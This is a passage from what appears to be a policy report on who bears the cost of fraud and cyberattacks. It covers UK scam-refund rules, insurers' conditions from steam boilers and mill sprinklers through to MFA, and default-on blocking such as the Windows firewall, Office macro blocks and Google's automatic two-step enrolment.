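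Victims have gained from the refunds themselves. In Frontier Economics' data, firms refunded 65% of all scam losses after the change, up from 54% before it. The PSR (2026) reports a higher rate, 88% of the money lost in the 18 months to March 2026, because it counts only claims within the scheme.

### Honest payments that banks delayed

Nobody knows how many legitimate payments these controls have stopped. Frontier Economics could not estimate the number because firms did not provide comparable data on how often they held payments or how often those holds were mistaken. When a member of parliament asked in June 2026 how often banks had used the new delay power in 2025, the Treasury replied that it does not collect the data (HM Treasury, *Payments*, 2026). The FCA had planned to gather evidence on the number and value of delayed payments, according to Bird & Bird's *The FCA issues Dear CEO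 letters*.

This gap is serious because a liability shift can lead banks to block too many payments as well as too few. The bank now pays for a scam that it lets through, but the customer bears much of the cost when the bank wrongly stops a payment. Someone buying a house may lose the purchase, and a small company may be unable to pay its staff. If a wrong stop costs the bank £50 and the customer another £200, a bank that counts only its own £50 will hold some payments that it would have been better to release. FCA guidance corrects for this a little by warning that a bank may have to compensate a customer for costs that a delay causes.

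In the interviews, one firm said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before" and called the extra questions an annoyance and a nuisance. Another said it had held more payments after the rule began, but had since become faster and stopped fewer genuine ones. An industry participant described a bank locking a customer out of online banking after a £13 payment to a shop, though this may have been an isolated case.

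There is little sign of widespread damage. The number of Faster Payments grew by 12% in the scheme's first year, and the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, reported relatively few complaints about delays. But total use is only a rough measure of false alarms, since people rarely stop using bank transfers because a bank held one.

### Singapore, the US and Ireland

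Singapore started by blocking payments rather than by changing who bears the loss. After criminals used fake text messages to pose as OCBC, one of the country's largest banks, and steal from its customers, the authorities and the banks quickly introduced cooling-off periods. A newly registered device could no longer approve payments immediately, so a thief with a stolen password had to wait, which gave the customer or the bank time to notice. A later law lets the police restrict the account of someone they believe is about to pay a scammer, even if that person insists on paying.

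The cooling-off period resembles a mandate that follows an accident, and it arrived much faster than Britain's compulsory refunds, which came eight years after the super-complaint. It is a hard block against a thief who needs to act quickly, whereas the police power is a hard block against the victim, which raises a harder question about how far the state should stop adults from spending their own money. A refund rule avoids that question by letting the bank decide, but the bank may then stop the customer's payment with less public scrutiny.

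American politicians have been less willing to move the loss to banks. In July 2026 the Republican majority on the House Financial Services Committee supported giving banks longer to make funds available, but declined to make them cover scam payments that customers had authorised (Pape, 2026, *GOP fraud plan*). Banks would have more time to stop scams but little financial reason to do so. US banks had to refund disputed cash withdrawals long before British banks did, but the US is now more cautious than Britain about refunds.

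In the European Union, customers still bear most of the losses from fraudulent transfers. More than 10% of people in Ireland reported being a victim of some kind of fraud in 2025, up from 3.9% in 2019, and in December 2026 the regulator was still pressing banks to do more, according to The Irish Times' *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams, regulator says* (2026).

### Careless customers and small firms

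There is little evidence so far that refunds make customers careless, which would be Anderson's moral hazard in reverse. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew that the scheme existed, and the rest could not have become careless because of it. Firms rejected about 3% of claims, by value, because the customer had not been careful enough, and 0.5% because they concluded the customer had invented the scam.

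Those low rates are weaker evidence than they look, because firms told Frontier Economics that the standard of care was hard to apply even when they thought a customer had been reckless, and a few suspected more false claims than they could prove. Carelessness may also increase as more people learn about the scheme. But customers still have reasons to be careful, since even refunded victims face distress, paperwork and often a £100 deduction. American experience with cash machines is also mildly reassuring. According to Anderson, false claims cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year, even though the bank had to prove that the customer was lying.

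The cost to small firms is a stronger objection. The total cost of refunds stayed about the same because the fall in scams offset the higher refund rate, but changes in individual firms' annual costs ranged from a £14 million fall to an £18 million rise. Any increase was below 0.5% of revenue for most firms, but it was 2.6% for one. Small firms also have fewer customers to share the cost of monitoring software, and some complained that large banks would not investigate low-value claims before asking them for half the refund.

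A partial reply is that some of these firms had previously left other people to bear a large cost. Firms outside the voluntary code tended to have the highest scam rates, and a firm can grow quickly by opening accounts with few checks if somebody else pays when criminals use them. The rule is meant to raise the bill for such firms. A higher bill is harder to defend for a small firm with good controls that receives the money from one unusually large scam. Frontier Economics found no clear evidence that the scheme had driven firms out of the market, but one year is too short to rule that out.

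### Scams that move elsewhere

Criminals can avoid the better controls by steering victims towards payments the scheme does not cover. Losses from international transfer scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several fairly stable years. Scam payments to crypto exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, although they were already growing before the PSR finalised the rules. Which? (2026) also pointed to a sharp increase in scams using transfers within the same bank.

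Displacement on this scale could cancel most of the benefit. Frontier Economics' estimates, in millions of pounds a year, are:

| Item | Effect |
|---|---|
| Fall in scams that victims reported within six months | +73 |
| Firms' extra costs for prevention, claims and reporting | −44 to −56 |
| Net benefit on these figures | +17 to +29 |
| Fall in slower scams, if they fell at the same rate | +18 |
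| Rise in international scams, if the scheme caused all of it | −39 |
| Net benefit with both assumptions | −4 to +8 |

The table excludes refunds because they move money from firms to victims without changing the total loss. The last row probably overstates displacement, since some of the growth in international scams would have happened anyway. It also leaves out the cost of delaying legitimate payments and the distress that prevented scams would have caused. The scheme probably saved about as much as it cost in its first year, and possibly somewhat more.

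Extending refunds to international payments would close one gap, but a British regulator cannot make a foreign bank pay half of the refund, so the sending bank would have to bear the whole loss or leave part of it with the customer.

Banks argue that the law has overlooked technology and telecoms companies, which could also prevent scams. In the first half of 2026, 58% of cases began on online platforms and 16% through telecommunications networks. UK Finance wants these companies to face stronger duties and possibly contribute to the cost of prevention. Banks would benefit from sharing the cost, but their argument follows the same logic that moved the loss to them. A marketplace can remove a fake seller before anyone pays, while a bank sees only an ordinary-looking transfer to a stranger. Platforms have only a weak incentive to act for now, as enforcement of the UK's rules on fraudulent online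 advertising will not begin until at least 2027, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. The PSR plans a formal consultation in December 2026 on changes to its own scheme, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026).

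## Insurers as a trigger: boilers, sprinklers and multi-factor authentication

A company that has to pay for a loss can insure against it, which weakens the effect of a liability shift. A bank with full insurance against scam refunds would have little reason to hold a suspicious payment. But the insurer would have a reason to prevent the scam, and it could refuse to cover the bank unless it held such payments. Insurers have set conditions like this for factory boilers, cotton mills and, more recently, company logins, with uneven results.

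### What insurers can do, and what they need

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists the tools insurers use to reduce losses. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and so has an interest in the subject, but the article also covers insurers' failures. Five of the tools can lead a customer to install a preventive control:

| What the insurer does | Why it can work | What it depends on |
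|---|---|---|
| Inspects the customer's premises or systems | Finds faults the owner missed or ignored | Faults that an inspector can see or test for |
| Charges careful customers less | Gives the owner a financial reason to install a control | Loss data that show how much the control saves |
| Makes a control a condition of cover | The owner has to install it to stay insured | A way to check, and no rival that drops the condition |
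| Refuses cover altogether | The owner has to improve or carry the whole risk | Owners who need insurance and have few other insurers to try |
| Gives engineering advice | The owner learns which precautions matter | Records of what caused past losses, and premiums high enough to pay for experts |

In *Outsourcing Regulation*, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue that private insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they compare risk-based premiums to a tax on carelessness. A regulator has to decide whether everybody needs a safeguard, whereas an insurer can price the risk and let each owner decide whether to adopt it.

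A discount does not always add anything, though. Suppose a control costs $10,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of a $500,000 loss from 5% to 2%, saving $15,000 a year on average. If insurance pays 80% of any loss, $12,000 of that saving goes to the insurer.

| Owner | What the control seems worth to the owner | Does the owner buy it for $10,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, knows the true risk | $15,000 | Yes |
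| Insured, knows the true risk, gets no discount | $3,000 | No |
| Insured, knows the true risk, gets a $12,000 discount | $15,000 | Yes |
| Uninsured, thinks the control cuts the risk by only one percentage point | $5,000 | No |
| Insured, makes the same mistake, gets a $12,000 discount | $13,000 | Yes |

If an owner knows the true risk, insurance removes the reason to buy the control and the premium discount restores it, so the owner does what an uninsured owner would have done. Insurance improves on that only when the owner underestimates the control's value, because the insurer has seen enough losses to judge it more accurately. Trout calls this improvement a "net regulatory effect" and treats it as the real subject of the dispute, since nobody doubts that insurers can reduce some of the carelessness that insurance causes.

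Owners have more to lose when an insurer makes a safety control a condition of cover than when it offers a discount, because an owner who ignores the condition loses the whole policy. A condition also fails more easily, because owners can avoid it if even one rival insurer sells the same cover without it.

### Steamboats: two laws before any boiler insurer

American governments and insurers both tried to make boilers safer, and Congress acted first. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) quotes an estimate that exploding steamboat boilers killed some 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. In April 1838 an explosion on the *Moselle*, near Cincinnati, killed 151. The Senate had already passed a safety bill that year, and the disaster prompted the House to act, much as the Chatsworth crash prompted action on train braking 170 years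 later.

The 1838 law required inspections twice a year but gave inspectors no criteria. Inspectors' only income was the $5 that boat owners paid for each inspection, and inspections were often perfunctory or fraudulent. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

A second law, in 1852, set up a federal inspection service, and owners no longer paid for inspections. Once a year, inspectors had to pump water into each boiler at one and a half times its working pressure, so that a weak boiler would fail during the test rather than with passengers aboard. Boats also needed safety valves, which let steam out before the pressure bursts the boiler. One valve had to be in a locked case so that the crew could not override it, which made it a hard block.

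Langlois and colleagues calculated the number of explosions per person-mile travelled on the western rivers. The rate fell from about 80 per billion person-miles in 1825 to 8 in 1852, as builders improved boilers and the pumps that fed them. The 1838 law had no measurable effect. After the 1852 law, the rate fell further, to about 2. Explosions in 1853–60 were on average about 63% below a projection of the earlier trend.

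That figure probably overstates the law's effect. The projection for 1853 was 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles, higher than the actual rate in either of the two previous years. The gap also shrank from 77% in 1853 to 42% in 1860, because explosions were already declining on trend. The comparison between the two laws is still useful, because both required inspections but only the second gave inspectors a test that a bad boiler would fail.

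### Hartford Steam Boiler

Boilers also exploded in factories, which the law did not cover. According to a history of the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company published by Munich Re, an American boiler exploded almost every four days during the 1850s, and factory owners assumed that their boilers would explode and kill a worker or two.

Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* recounts that after a disastrous explosion in 1854, boiler users in Manchester formed an association to inspect boilers, though it offered no insurance. A second company combined inspection with insurance in 1859, and Hartford Steam Boiler brought the idea to the United States in 1866. Inspection therefore followed accidents, and insurance came later. Insurers provided a way to pay for inspections year after year without a law requiring them.

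Hartford charged 1% to 1.5% of the sum insured, so a factory with two boilers and $4,000 of cover might pay $40 a year. The industry spent about half of its premium income on inspection, a far larger share than a company would spend if it only collected premiums and paid claims. Fitch, in a paper marking the fiftieth anniversary of American boiler insurance, warned that cutting inspection spending sharply risked a disproportionate rise in losses.

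In 1915 the inspectors recorded 178,992 defects, of which 22,077 were dangerous. The defects included 1,489 overloaded safety valves, which might not open until the pressure was already too high. A factory owner could therefore have a preventive control that no longer worked, like the disabled switch at the Buncefield depot. An annual inspection could catch that, but a question on an application form probably would not.

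Limited competition may have helped, because for 17 years no other American company sold boiler insurance and an owner who resented the inspector could not buy a policy elsewhere. By the time Fitch wrote, 13 companies sold it and average rates had fallen below 1%, but inspection still took about half the premium. Insurers had less reason to compete by dropping inspections because customers were partly paying for them. A manufacturer gains more from avoiding an explosion than from a cheque afterwards.

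The number of explosions Hartford prevented is harder to establish. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* cites the company's records, which show that 170 boilers exploded in the United States in 1880, killing 259 people. That is nearly twice the annual number of explosions in the company's account of the 1850s. Factories had many more boilers by 1880, so the increase does not show that inspection failed, but 14 years of private inspection had not solved the problem.

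Locomotive boilers offer a rough comparison. Most were uninsured, and Fitch described their accident record as excessively heavy. Explosions fell noticeably only after federal regulators took control of the boilers' design, construction and inspection. This fits the idea that inspection made insured factories safer, but the evidence is weak because a boiler on a moving train is under different stresses from one in a basement, and Fitch had only a year or two of figures after the new rules.

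### From an insurer's standards to state law

In March 1905 an old reserve boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The chief engineer had distrusted it and used it only reluctantly. The explosion and fire killed 58 people. According to the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, Massachusetts created a Board of Boiler Rules within about two years, and the first national code for stationary boilers followed in 1915. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) maintains that code, and many state laws refer to it.

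The insurer Hartford wrote boiler standards in 1888, and the boiler manufacturers' association later adopted them, according to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*. When Massachusetts legislators wanted rules after Brockton, they could draw on decades of inspection practice, much as British regulators drew on an existing engineering standard after Buncefield.

Not every state passed a boiler law in response to the Brockton explosion. South Carolina passed one only in 2005, after 30 years and 19 failed bills, which business users had opposed. An explosion killed a boiler operator in the state capital that March, but the successful bill was already before the legislature.

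The South Carolina law also shows how state regulation and insurers' inspections merged. The state made boiler inspection compulsory, but insurers still supplied many of the inspectors, who may inspect the boilers their companies cover. An owner can comply with an insurance certificate showing that the boiler passed an inspection.

### Sprinklers in cotton mills

Boiler insurers mostly found faults. The mutual fire insurers of New England went further and made their customers install a new machine.

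In 1835 Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island mill owner, asked his insurer for a lower premium because he had built fire protection into his mill. The insurer refused. According to Hagley, an archive of business history, insurers were raising rates for all mill owners that year, whatever their record. Allen and other owners set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. It accepted only factories with good protection and returned unspent premiums to them, according to *Our history* by FM, the company's successor.

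Henry Parmelee, who owned a piano factory in New Haven, also could not persuade his insurer to charge less, so he spent years designing an automatic sprinkler. He patented it in August 1874, according to Today in CT History's *A Piano Maker’s Play to Cut Insurance Rates Nets Him Millions* (2023). A sprinkler works like an automatic trip because it puts water on a fire without waiting for anybody to notice it.

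Mill owners were slow to buy sprinklers. Atkinson (1900), in *The Prevention of Loss by Fire*, recalled that when he became president of the Boston Manufacturers Mutual in 1878, people in the business knew about sprinklers but almost entirely ignored them. The mutuals had by then offered careful owners cheap cover for four decades, with early rates about three-quarters of what ordinary insurers charged, but this had not been enough to make sprinklers widespread.

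The risk grew as mills became taller and machines faster, and as owners brought in mineral oil and electricity. Atkinson became convinced that the mutuals would collapse if they could not meet these hazards. He told his colleagues that sprinklers must become a condition of cover, "cost what it might". Some were sceptical and two were firmly opposed. He relied on the experience of a few manufacturers, notably Edward Kilburn and Thomas Borden, who had installed sprinklers on their own initiative. The installation was more than half done in ten years and complete in twenty.

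When Atkinson took over, the mutuals had no tables of past losses or classes of risk, and relied largely on the memories of two men. He divided the company's business into ten classes. Losses had exceeded 60% of premiums in one class but were only 10% in another. The company raised rates and demanded more protection where losses were high. It also replaced roughly annual visits with quarterly inspections, and cancelled a large amount of insurance on mills that could not meet its standard.

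The records showed causes of fire that individual owners had little chance of spotting, because a mill owner might see one serious fire in a lifetime, while the insurer could compare dozens. This is the kind of knowledge that Ben-Shahar and Logue have in mind. Broken lanterns had started many fires, and the inspectors could not find one safe lantern in any of the mills. Atkinson worked with a manufacturer for five years to develop safe ones. Other fires began in rats' nests of oily rags behind panels under the roof, so the company had the panels removed.

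Even so, the first sprinkler standard was too narrow. It covered rooms where workers handled loose fibre but left out weaving rooms and engine rooms. The mutuals had renewed one mill's policies on condition that the owner extend the sprinklers throughout. The work was six weeks from completion when a fire began beside the engine. The alterations had put the mill's steam pump out of action, and the fire caused the largest single loss in the mutuals' history.

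Sprinklers meet the report's four tests for a trigger better than boilers do. The device was available, most owners ignored it, insurers made it a condition of cover, and most owners then installed it at their own expense. The city warehouses that the mutuals did not insure provide a comparison group. Atkinson's inspectors found cellars full of rubbish there, and "worthless hose hung up to satisfy the 'insurance man'".

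The comparison is still imperfect. Atkinson was describing his own programme, and the mutuals chose careful owners and expelled neglectful ones, so their members might have bought sprinklers sooner than other people anyway. Atkinson also thought mutual insurance could not work safely in crowded city blocks, where a careful owner's building could burn down because of a careless neighbour whom neither the owner nor the insurer could control.

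### Cyber insurance before the ransomware wave

For years, cyber insurers did little to spread multi-factor authentication, though it seemed an obvious candidate for the same treatment. It was cheap, effective against stolen passwords and already built into many services.

Woods and Moore, in *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?*, interviewed nine underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market. They also reviewed other studies, mostly of policies from before ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) became a major problem. One study of 44 application forms found only basic questions about the applicant's technology. Another found that 45% of the pricing formulas insurers had filed with US regulators did not include security. One underwriter said of discounts that "it is not like a 10% discount if you take good logs".

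Competition explains much of this. Insurance brokers steered customers towards the insurers with the easiest applications, and Woods and Moore describe a "race to the bottom". Brokers usually earn a percentage of the premium, so they gain more from broad cover with few obligations than from a cheap policy with many. In California, premiums were still falling in 2019. Many of the underwriters wanted a harder market, with less insurance on offer, so that they could ask tougher questions.

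The insurers also had no loss tables like Atkinson's. They recorded claims in inconsistent formats, and security companies, unlike makers of fire doors, had not shown that their products reduced losses. Insurers were much better at helping after an attack, when they could send in lawyers and technical experts. Woods and Moore call this the success story of cyber insurance. The insurers had therefore improved their customers' corrective controls but done little about the preventive ones.

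### MFA becomes a condition of cover

The attacks then got worse. According to Talesh's *Insuring Cyberinsecurity*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported in January 2021 on attacks against cloud services and found that victims had not been enforcing MFA. Ransomware struck Colonial Pipeline, a major US fuel pipeline operator, the same year. The cyber insurance market was also growing. Written premiums in the US were $3.1 billion in 2019, and an industry estimate from 2022 put them at $6.5 billion. The increase reflects both higher prices and more customers, so it is a poor measure of how much harder insurers were pressing each customer.

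By 2022 at least some insurers were insisting on MFA. The clearest evidence is a lawsuit over a cyber policy that Travelers, a large American insurer, issued in April that year to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. The company had stated that it used MFA, a condition of getting cover, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022). In May ransomware hit the company, apparently for the second time in two years, as the law firm Reed Smith (2022) noted. Travelers investigated and found that MFA protected the firewall but not the servers or other systems, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson.

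Travelers sued in July to cancel the $1 million policy. In August both sides agreed to treat it as void from the start, with no cover for any past or future claim (Insurance Journal (2022)). Because they settled, the court never ruled on how false a statement about MFA has to be before an insurer can cancel a policy.

Ben-Shahar and Logue regard this kind of cancellation as an efficient way to enforce honesty. If an insurer has 1,000 customers and 20 of them claim in a year, it can take everyone's word at first and then carefully check only those 20 applications. Customers who know this have a reason to tell the truth.

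The saving has a drawback. Travelers discovered the missing MFA only after the attack, so it was using a detective control to check on its customer's preventive one. An inspection beforehand, like a boiler inspector's, would have found the gap. Checking afterwards also doesn't help customers who answer wrongly because they have misunderstood the question. For example, a company with MFA only on its firewall might sincerely believe that it "has MFA".

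Before Travelers, Columbia Casualty had sought to avoid covering a breach at Cottage Health, arguing that Cottage had misdescribed its security. The insurer relied partly on a clause about "Minimum Required Practices" and argued that an innocent mistake was enough to void the policy, according to Inside Privacy. Woods and Moore report a widespread view that the customer should have negotiated such terms away. A few years later, insurers commonly required MFA, which suggests how far bargaining power had moved towards them.

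### MFA that only satisfies the form

At an industry conference in October 2022, specialists described how companies responded when insurers asked about MFA (Insurance Journal's *What Cyber Underwriters Miss*). Some exempted their executives, who found it inconvenient but were probably the people attackers most wanted to impersonate. Others turned it on but left older login methods that bypassed it. Two of the speakers worked for security companies and had an interest in finding such gaps, but the Travelers case was a real example.

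Insurers could not easily check more closely. John Merchant, an underwriter, said that anyone selling policies in volume needs a blunt cut-off and often has to settle for a yes-or-no answer. The arithmetic is similar to Hartford's, in that half of a small premium buys very little of an expert's time. A boiler inspection also holds good for months, whereas an administrator can exempt an account from MFA the morning after a check.

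Many small businesses had not even reached this stage. In a July 2022 survey, 54% of small and medium-sized firms said they did not use MFA, and 47% of those firms said they did not understand it or see its value. These are the owners in the last two rows of the worked example. An insurer with good data could do the most good among them, but it can only influence those who buy a policy.

### Did insurers cause the rise in MFA?

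Several other things pushed companies the same way at the time. Government agencies were recommending MFA, software firms were making it compulsory for some users, and the attacks themselves gave managers a reason to act. Each would have left a somewhat different trace:

- If insurers were responsible, companies should have adopted MFA around the date they renewed their policies, and uninsured companies should have lagged behind.
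- If government advice was responsible, adoption should have risen among insured and uninsured companies alike, soonest among those that deal with government.
- If software firms were responsible, adoption should have jumped among users of particular products, whether or not they had insurance.
- If fear of attack was responsible, adoption should have risen first in the industries that suffered most.

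The evidence that insurers triggered the move is suggestive. Investigators found partial MFA, on a firewall or for everyone except the executives, which looks like companies trying to answer yes to an insurer's question. One underwriter at the October 2022 conference said her customers' IT budgets had been rising as the market hardened. But carelessness would also produce partial MFA, and the underwriter saw only companies that wanted insurance.

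Insurers' conditions also cannot directly explain what most organisations did, because only 45% bought any cyber cover in 2022, according to a government figure that Talesh cites. A change in a widely used product can affect far more organisations at once. Insurers were probably one of several triggers for companies that wanted cover. The case that they triggered the change is much weaker than it is for sprinklers, where a group of insurers imposed the condition on all their members and made sure the work was completed.

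A requirement that appears in a hard market may not outlast it. When insurers have to compete for customers again, the process that Woods and Moore described before 2020 should return, and the insurer with the shortest questionnaire should win business. Companies would not necessarily turn MFA off, because they have already done most of the work of setting it up and getting staff used to it. Insurers are more likely to drop the follow-up question about who is exempt, since a broker can negotiate it away without anyone noticing a difference until there is a claim.

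### The dispute over private regulation

Optimists and sceptics about insurance tend to cite different industries. Ben-Shahar and Logue draw on workers' compensation, where insurers adjust an employer's premium to its accident record, and report some direct evidence that this has made workplaces safer. The sceptics' best-known examples, which Trout attributes to the law professors Abraham and Schwarcz, are of insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, failed to coordinate, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information.

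Drawing on interviews, observation and industry documents, Talesh argues that cyber insurers' risk management services make insurers and customers look responsible without doing much for security, and calls the insurers "symbolic regulators". Regulators then defer to the insurers' practices without evidence that they work. The problem predates computers, since the hose that Atkinson's inspectors found in city warehouses was symbolic in the same sense.

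Each side is right about its own cases. Hartford and the factory mutuals did much of what the optimists describe. They had engineers who visited the premises, records of what caused losses, and customers who could not easily go elsewhere. Cyber insurers before 2020 had few of these advantages. The MFA condition is a partial exception, because insurers did make companies act but often could not tell whether a company had set up MFA properly.

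The type of risk also matters, because thieves can adapt to a control. An insurer that learned how to prevent one boiler explosion could use the lesson for decades, but a thief blocked by MFA can look for an executive who doesn't have it. Claims data from three years ago may therefore describe attacks that nobody uses any more, which makes it harder for a cyber insurer to know more than its customers.

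Competition between insurers could be easier to fix, at least in principle. The factory mutuals shared inspectors and their executives met every month. The payment card industry also coordinated, writing one security standard and making every shop that takes cards follow it. But Woods and Moore point out that insurers who agreed on common security terms would probably break competition law. They add that investigators nearly always find a card company's customer in breach of the standard after a major theft, so a common rule does not guarantee honest compliance.

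Trout's preferred solution is for a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, to cover the largest AI developers. Developers could not escape its conditions by changing insurer, and all the loss data would be in one place. But a sole insurer could also make a mistake for the whole industry, with no rival whose better results would expose it. The mutuals' first standard, for example, did not require sprinklers in engine rooms, and they recognised the problem only after some time and the burning of at least one mill.

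## Software suppliers that switch blocking on by default

A software supplier can turn blocking on for everyone who uses its product, except those who opt out, by changing one setting, while an insurer can set conditions only for companies that want insurance. A mandate also covers many companies at once, but each company has to do the work of complying, whereas a supplier that changes a default does most of that work for them.

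When blocking is on by default, users who need to change the setting also have a reason to look for it. Someone whose firewall wrongly blocks a printer finds out the next time they print, whereas someone with no firewall sees nothing wrong until an attack.

Switching blocking on by default also multiplies wrong stops. Suppose a program has 100 million users, and each year the block would stop an attack on 1 in 1,000 of them but wrongly stop legitimate activity by 1 in 100 users.

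| Setting | Users with the block on | Attacks stopped per year | Users wrongly stopped per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off by default, and 10% turn it on | 10 million | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| On by default, and 5% turn it off | 95 million | 95,000 | 950,000 |

The false-alarm rule gives the same result in both rows because attacks stopped and wrong stops grow together. But many of the 950,000 people wrongly stopped will complain to the supplier, while almost none of the 95,000 people protected will thank it, because most never learn that an attack failed.

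### The Windows firewall

Microsoft released Windows XP in 2001 with a built-in firewall that could refuse unsolicited connections, but left it off by default. According to Andersen and Abella (2004) in *Part 2*, a section of Microsoft's guide to a later update, many users found it too difficult to turn on. The firewall also blocked things people wanted to do, such as sharing a printer over a network (eWeek, *Windows XP SP2*). In a 2003 discussion among network operators, NANOG's *Microsoft to ship new versions with firewall enabled*, the head of a small internet provider described walking customers through turning it off because their email would suddenly stop working.

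The Blaster worm began to spread on 11 August 2003, using a flaw that Microsoft had patched in July. Within days, Microsoft's Steven Lipner said that new copies of Windows XP would ship with the firewall on (Bekker, 2003, *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm*). Russ Cooper, a longtime critic of the company's security, said this was the first time Microsoft had changed the defaults of an existing product.

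Existing users got the change a year later, in an update called Service Pack 2 (SP2). By then another worm, Sasser, had spread through a flaw that the firewall would also have kept it from reaching.

Windows XP Service Pack 2 also made mistaken blocks less disruptive. Windows now kept a list of programs that could receive connections, and asked the user what to do when a new program tried to receive them. Users with administrator rights could therefore override a block, but other users could not.

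A small experiment suggests that the firewall worked. *Unprotected PCs fall to hacker bots in four minutes* (Keizer, 2004) describes how the firm AvanteGarde connected six computers to the internet for two weeks. Attackers took over the one running the previous version of XP in four minutes on average. They never got into the SP2 machine, or into one that ran the older version with another company's free firewall. SP2 included many other security improvements, but these can't explain why the older system with a firewall also survived. AvanteGarde tested only one machine of each kind.

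Microsoft's own data covered far more computers. Its malware removal tool cleaned 5.7 million PCs between January 2005 and March 2006. After adjusting for how often the tool ran on each version of Windows, Windows XP SP2 accounted for 3% of the clean-ups and older versions of XP for 63%, according to CRN's *Backdoors, Bots Biggest Threats To Windows* (2006). Matt Braverman of Microsoft said he could not claim that SP2 was the only reason for the difference, since people who install updates are probably also more careful about what they open.

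A default also affects only people who install the version that contains it. SP2 was still "not all that widely deployed" a year after its release, according to eWeek's *Are We Ready for the Windows Server Worm?*.

### Office macros

A macro is a small program stored inside a document. Companies use macros to automate spreadsheets and reports, and criminals use them to install malware. For years, Office warned users who opened a file from the internet that contained macros, but they could still run the macros by clicking a button. Thurrott quotes Microsoft's Kellie Eickmeyer as saying that attackers sent such files to people "who unknowingly enable them".

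In February 2022 Microsoft announced that it would remove the button that let users enable macros in Office files from the internet. Under the new default, described in Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, users have to open the file's properties and tick a box to unblock it. This is still a soft stop, since users can override it, but it takes enough steps to interrupt someone who clicks through warnings out of habit. Companies could already block these macros with a policy setting, so those that hadn't did not lack the technology. Makers of coding agents face a similar choice about how easily a user can approve a risky step.

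Preview users got the default macro block in April. Microsoft withdrew it in July after some customers complained, and the withdrawal drew a backlash from security experts, according to The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block*. In a statement that Malwarebytes (2022) reproduced, Microsoft said the withdrawal was temporary and that it wanted to make the feature easier to use. The general rollout resumed on 27 July, and companies on the slowest update schedule received the block in January 2023.

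Attackers had already begun to change their methods. The security company Proofpoint found in *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) that their use of macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Only preview users had the new default for ordinary macros by then, so much of the fall probably came from attackers preparing for the block. Microsoft had also announced in October 2021 that it would disable an older type of Excel macro.

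Over the same months, campaigns using container files (which bundle other files together) and Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%. Because the two percentages start from different totals, we can't tell from them whether attacks fell overall. In early 2023 several criminal groups switched to files from OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. IBM saw very little of this after March and thought this was likely because Microsoft had also started blocking dangerous files inside OneNote documents. Each new default made one method less useful, but a supplier that stopped after the first would have gained much less than readers might assume from the 66% figure.

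### Google's automatic enrolment

Google introduced two-step login, its name for MFA, in 2011. By January 2018 fewer than 10% of active accounts used it, according to CyberScoop's *Less than 10 percent of Google users turn on two-factor authentication*. Google's Grzegorz Milka said the company had not made it the default for fear that the inconvenience would drive users away. Google knew that stolen passwords were common, having found 67 million valid Google passwords in stolen data it collected in 2016.

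In 2021 Google began to enrol people in two-step verification automatically. It started with accounts that already had suitable backup methods (Mardini and Kim, 2021, *Making sign-in safer and more convenient*), which would have reduced the number of people locked out. The second step could be as simple as a tap on a phone. Google had therefore reduced the harm from wrongly blocking users before it changed the default, as Microsoft had with the firewall.

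*Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) reported that by February 2022 Google had enrolled more than 150 million people in two-step verification and seen a 50% decrease in compromised accounts among them. According to 9to5Google (2022), the comparison was with people who were not enrolled. If so, part of the difference may come from how Google chose the accounts, because people who have set up backup methods may also choose better passwords.

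The fall is much smaller than the 99.2% of account compromise attacks that MFA can block, according to Microsoft's *Azure mandatory multifactor authentication*. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because Microsoft counts attacks and Google counts accounts. If MFA stops a hundred password-guessing attempts on an account but fails to stop one attack that uses a fake login page, it has blocked 99% of the attacks and the account is still compromised.

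*Mandatory MFA is coming to Google Cloud* (Upadhyay, 2024) reports that 70% of Google's users had two-step login by November 2024. Google has billions of users, so the first 150 million can explain only a small part of the rise. But after Google had offered the feature as an option for seven years, fewer than one user in ten had adopted it.

### Rules for bulk email

Google and Yahoo's 2024 email rules require work from senders outside their own services. Since February 2024, anyone who sends about 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts has had to authenticate them, which means proving that they come from the domain they claim. Yahoo introduced similar rules. Google explained in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that many large senders had badly configured systems, which let attackers hide among them.

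Messages from senders who don't comply may arrive slowly or go to spam, according to OneSignal, a company that sends email for other businesses. Senders cannot opt out, so the rule is effectively a private mandate for them.

Google reported 65% fewer unauthenticated messages to Gmail users and 265 billion fewer such messages in 2024, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Valimail sells email authentication, but the figures are Google's. They measure compliance better than safety, because many unauthenticated messages were harmless and criminals can authenticate mail from domains they own. By Berezin's count, the rules did not raise the share of DMARC policies set to block fake mail.

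### Compulsory MFA in the cloud

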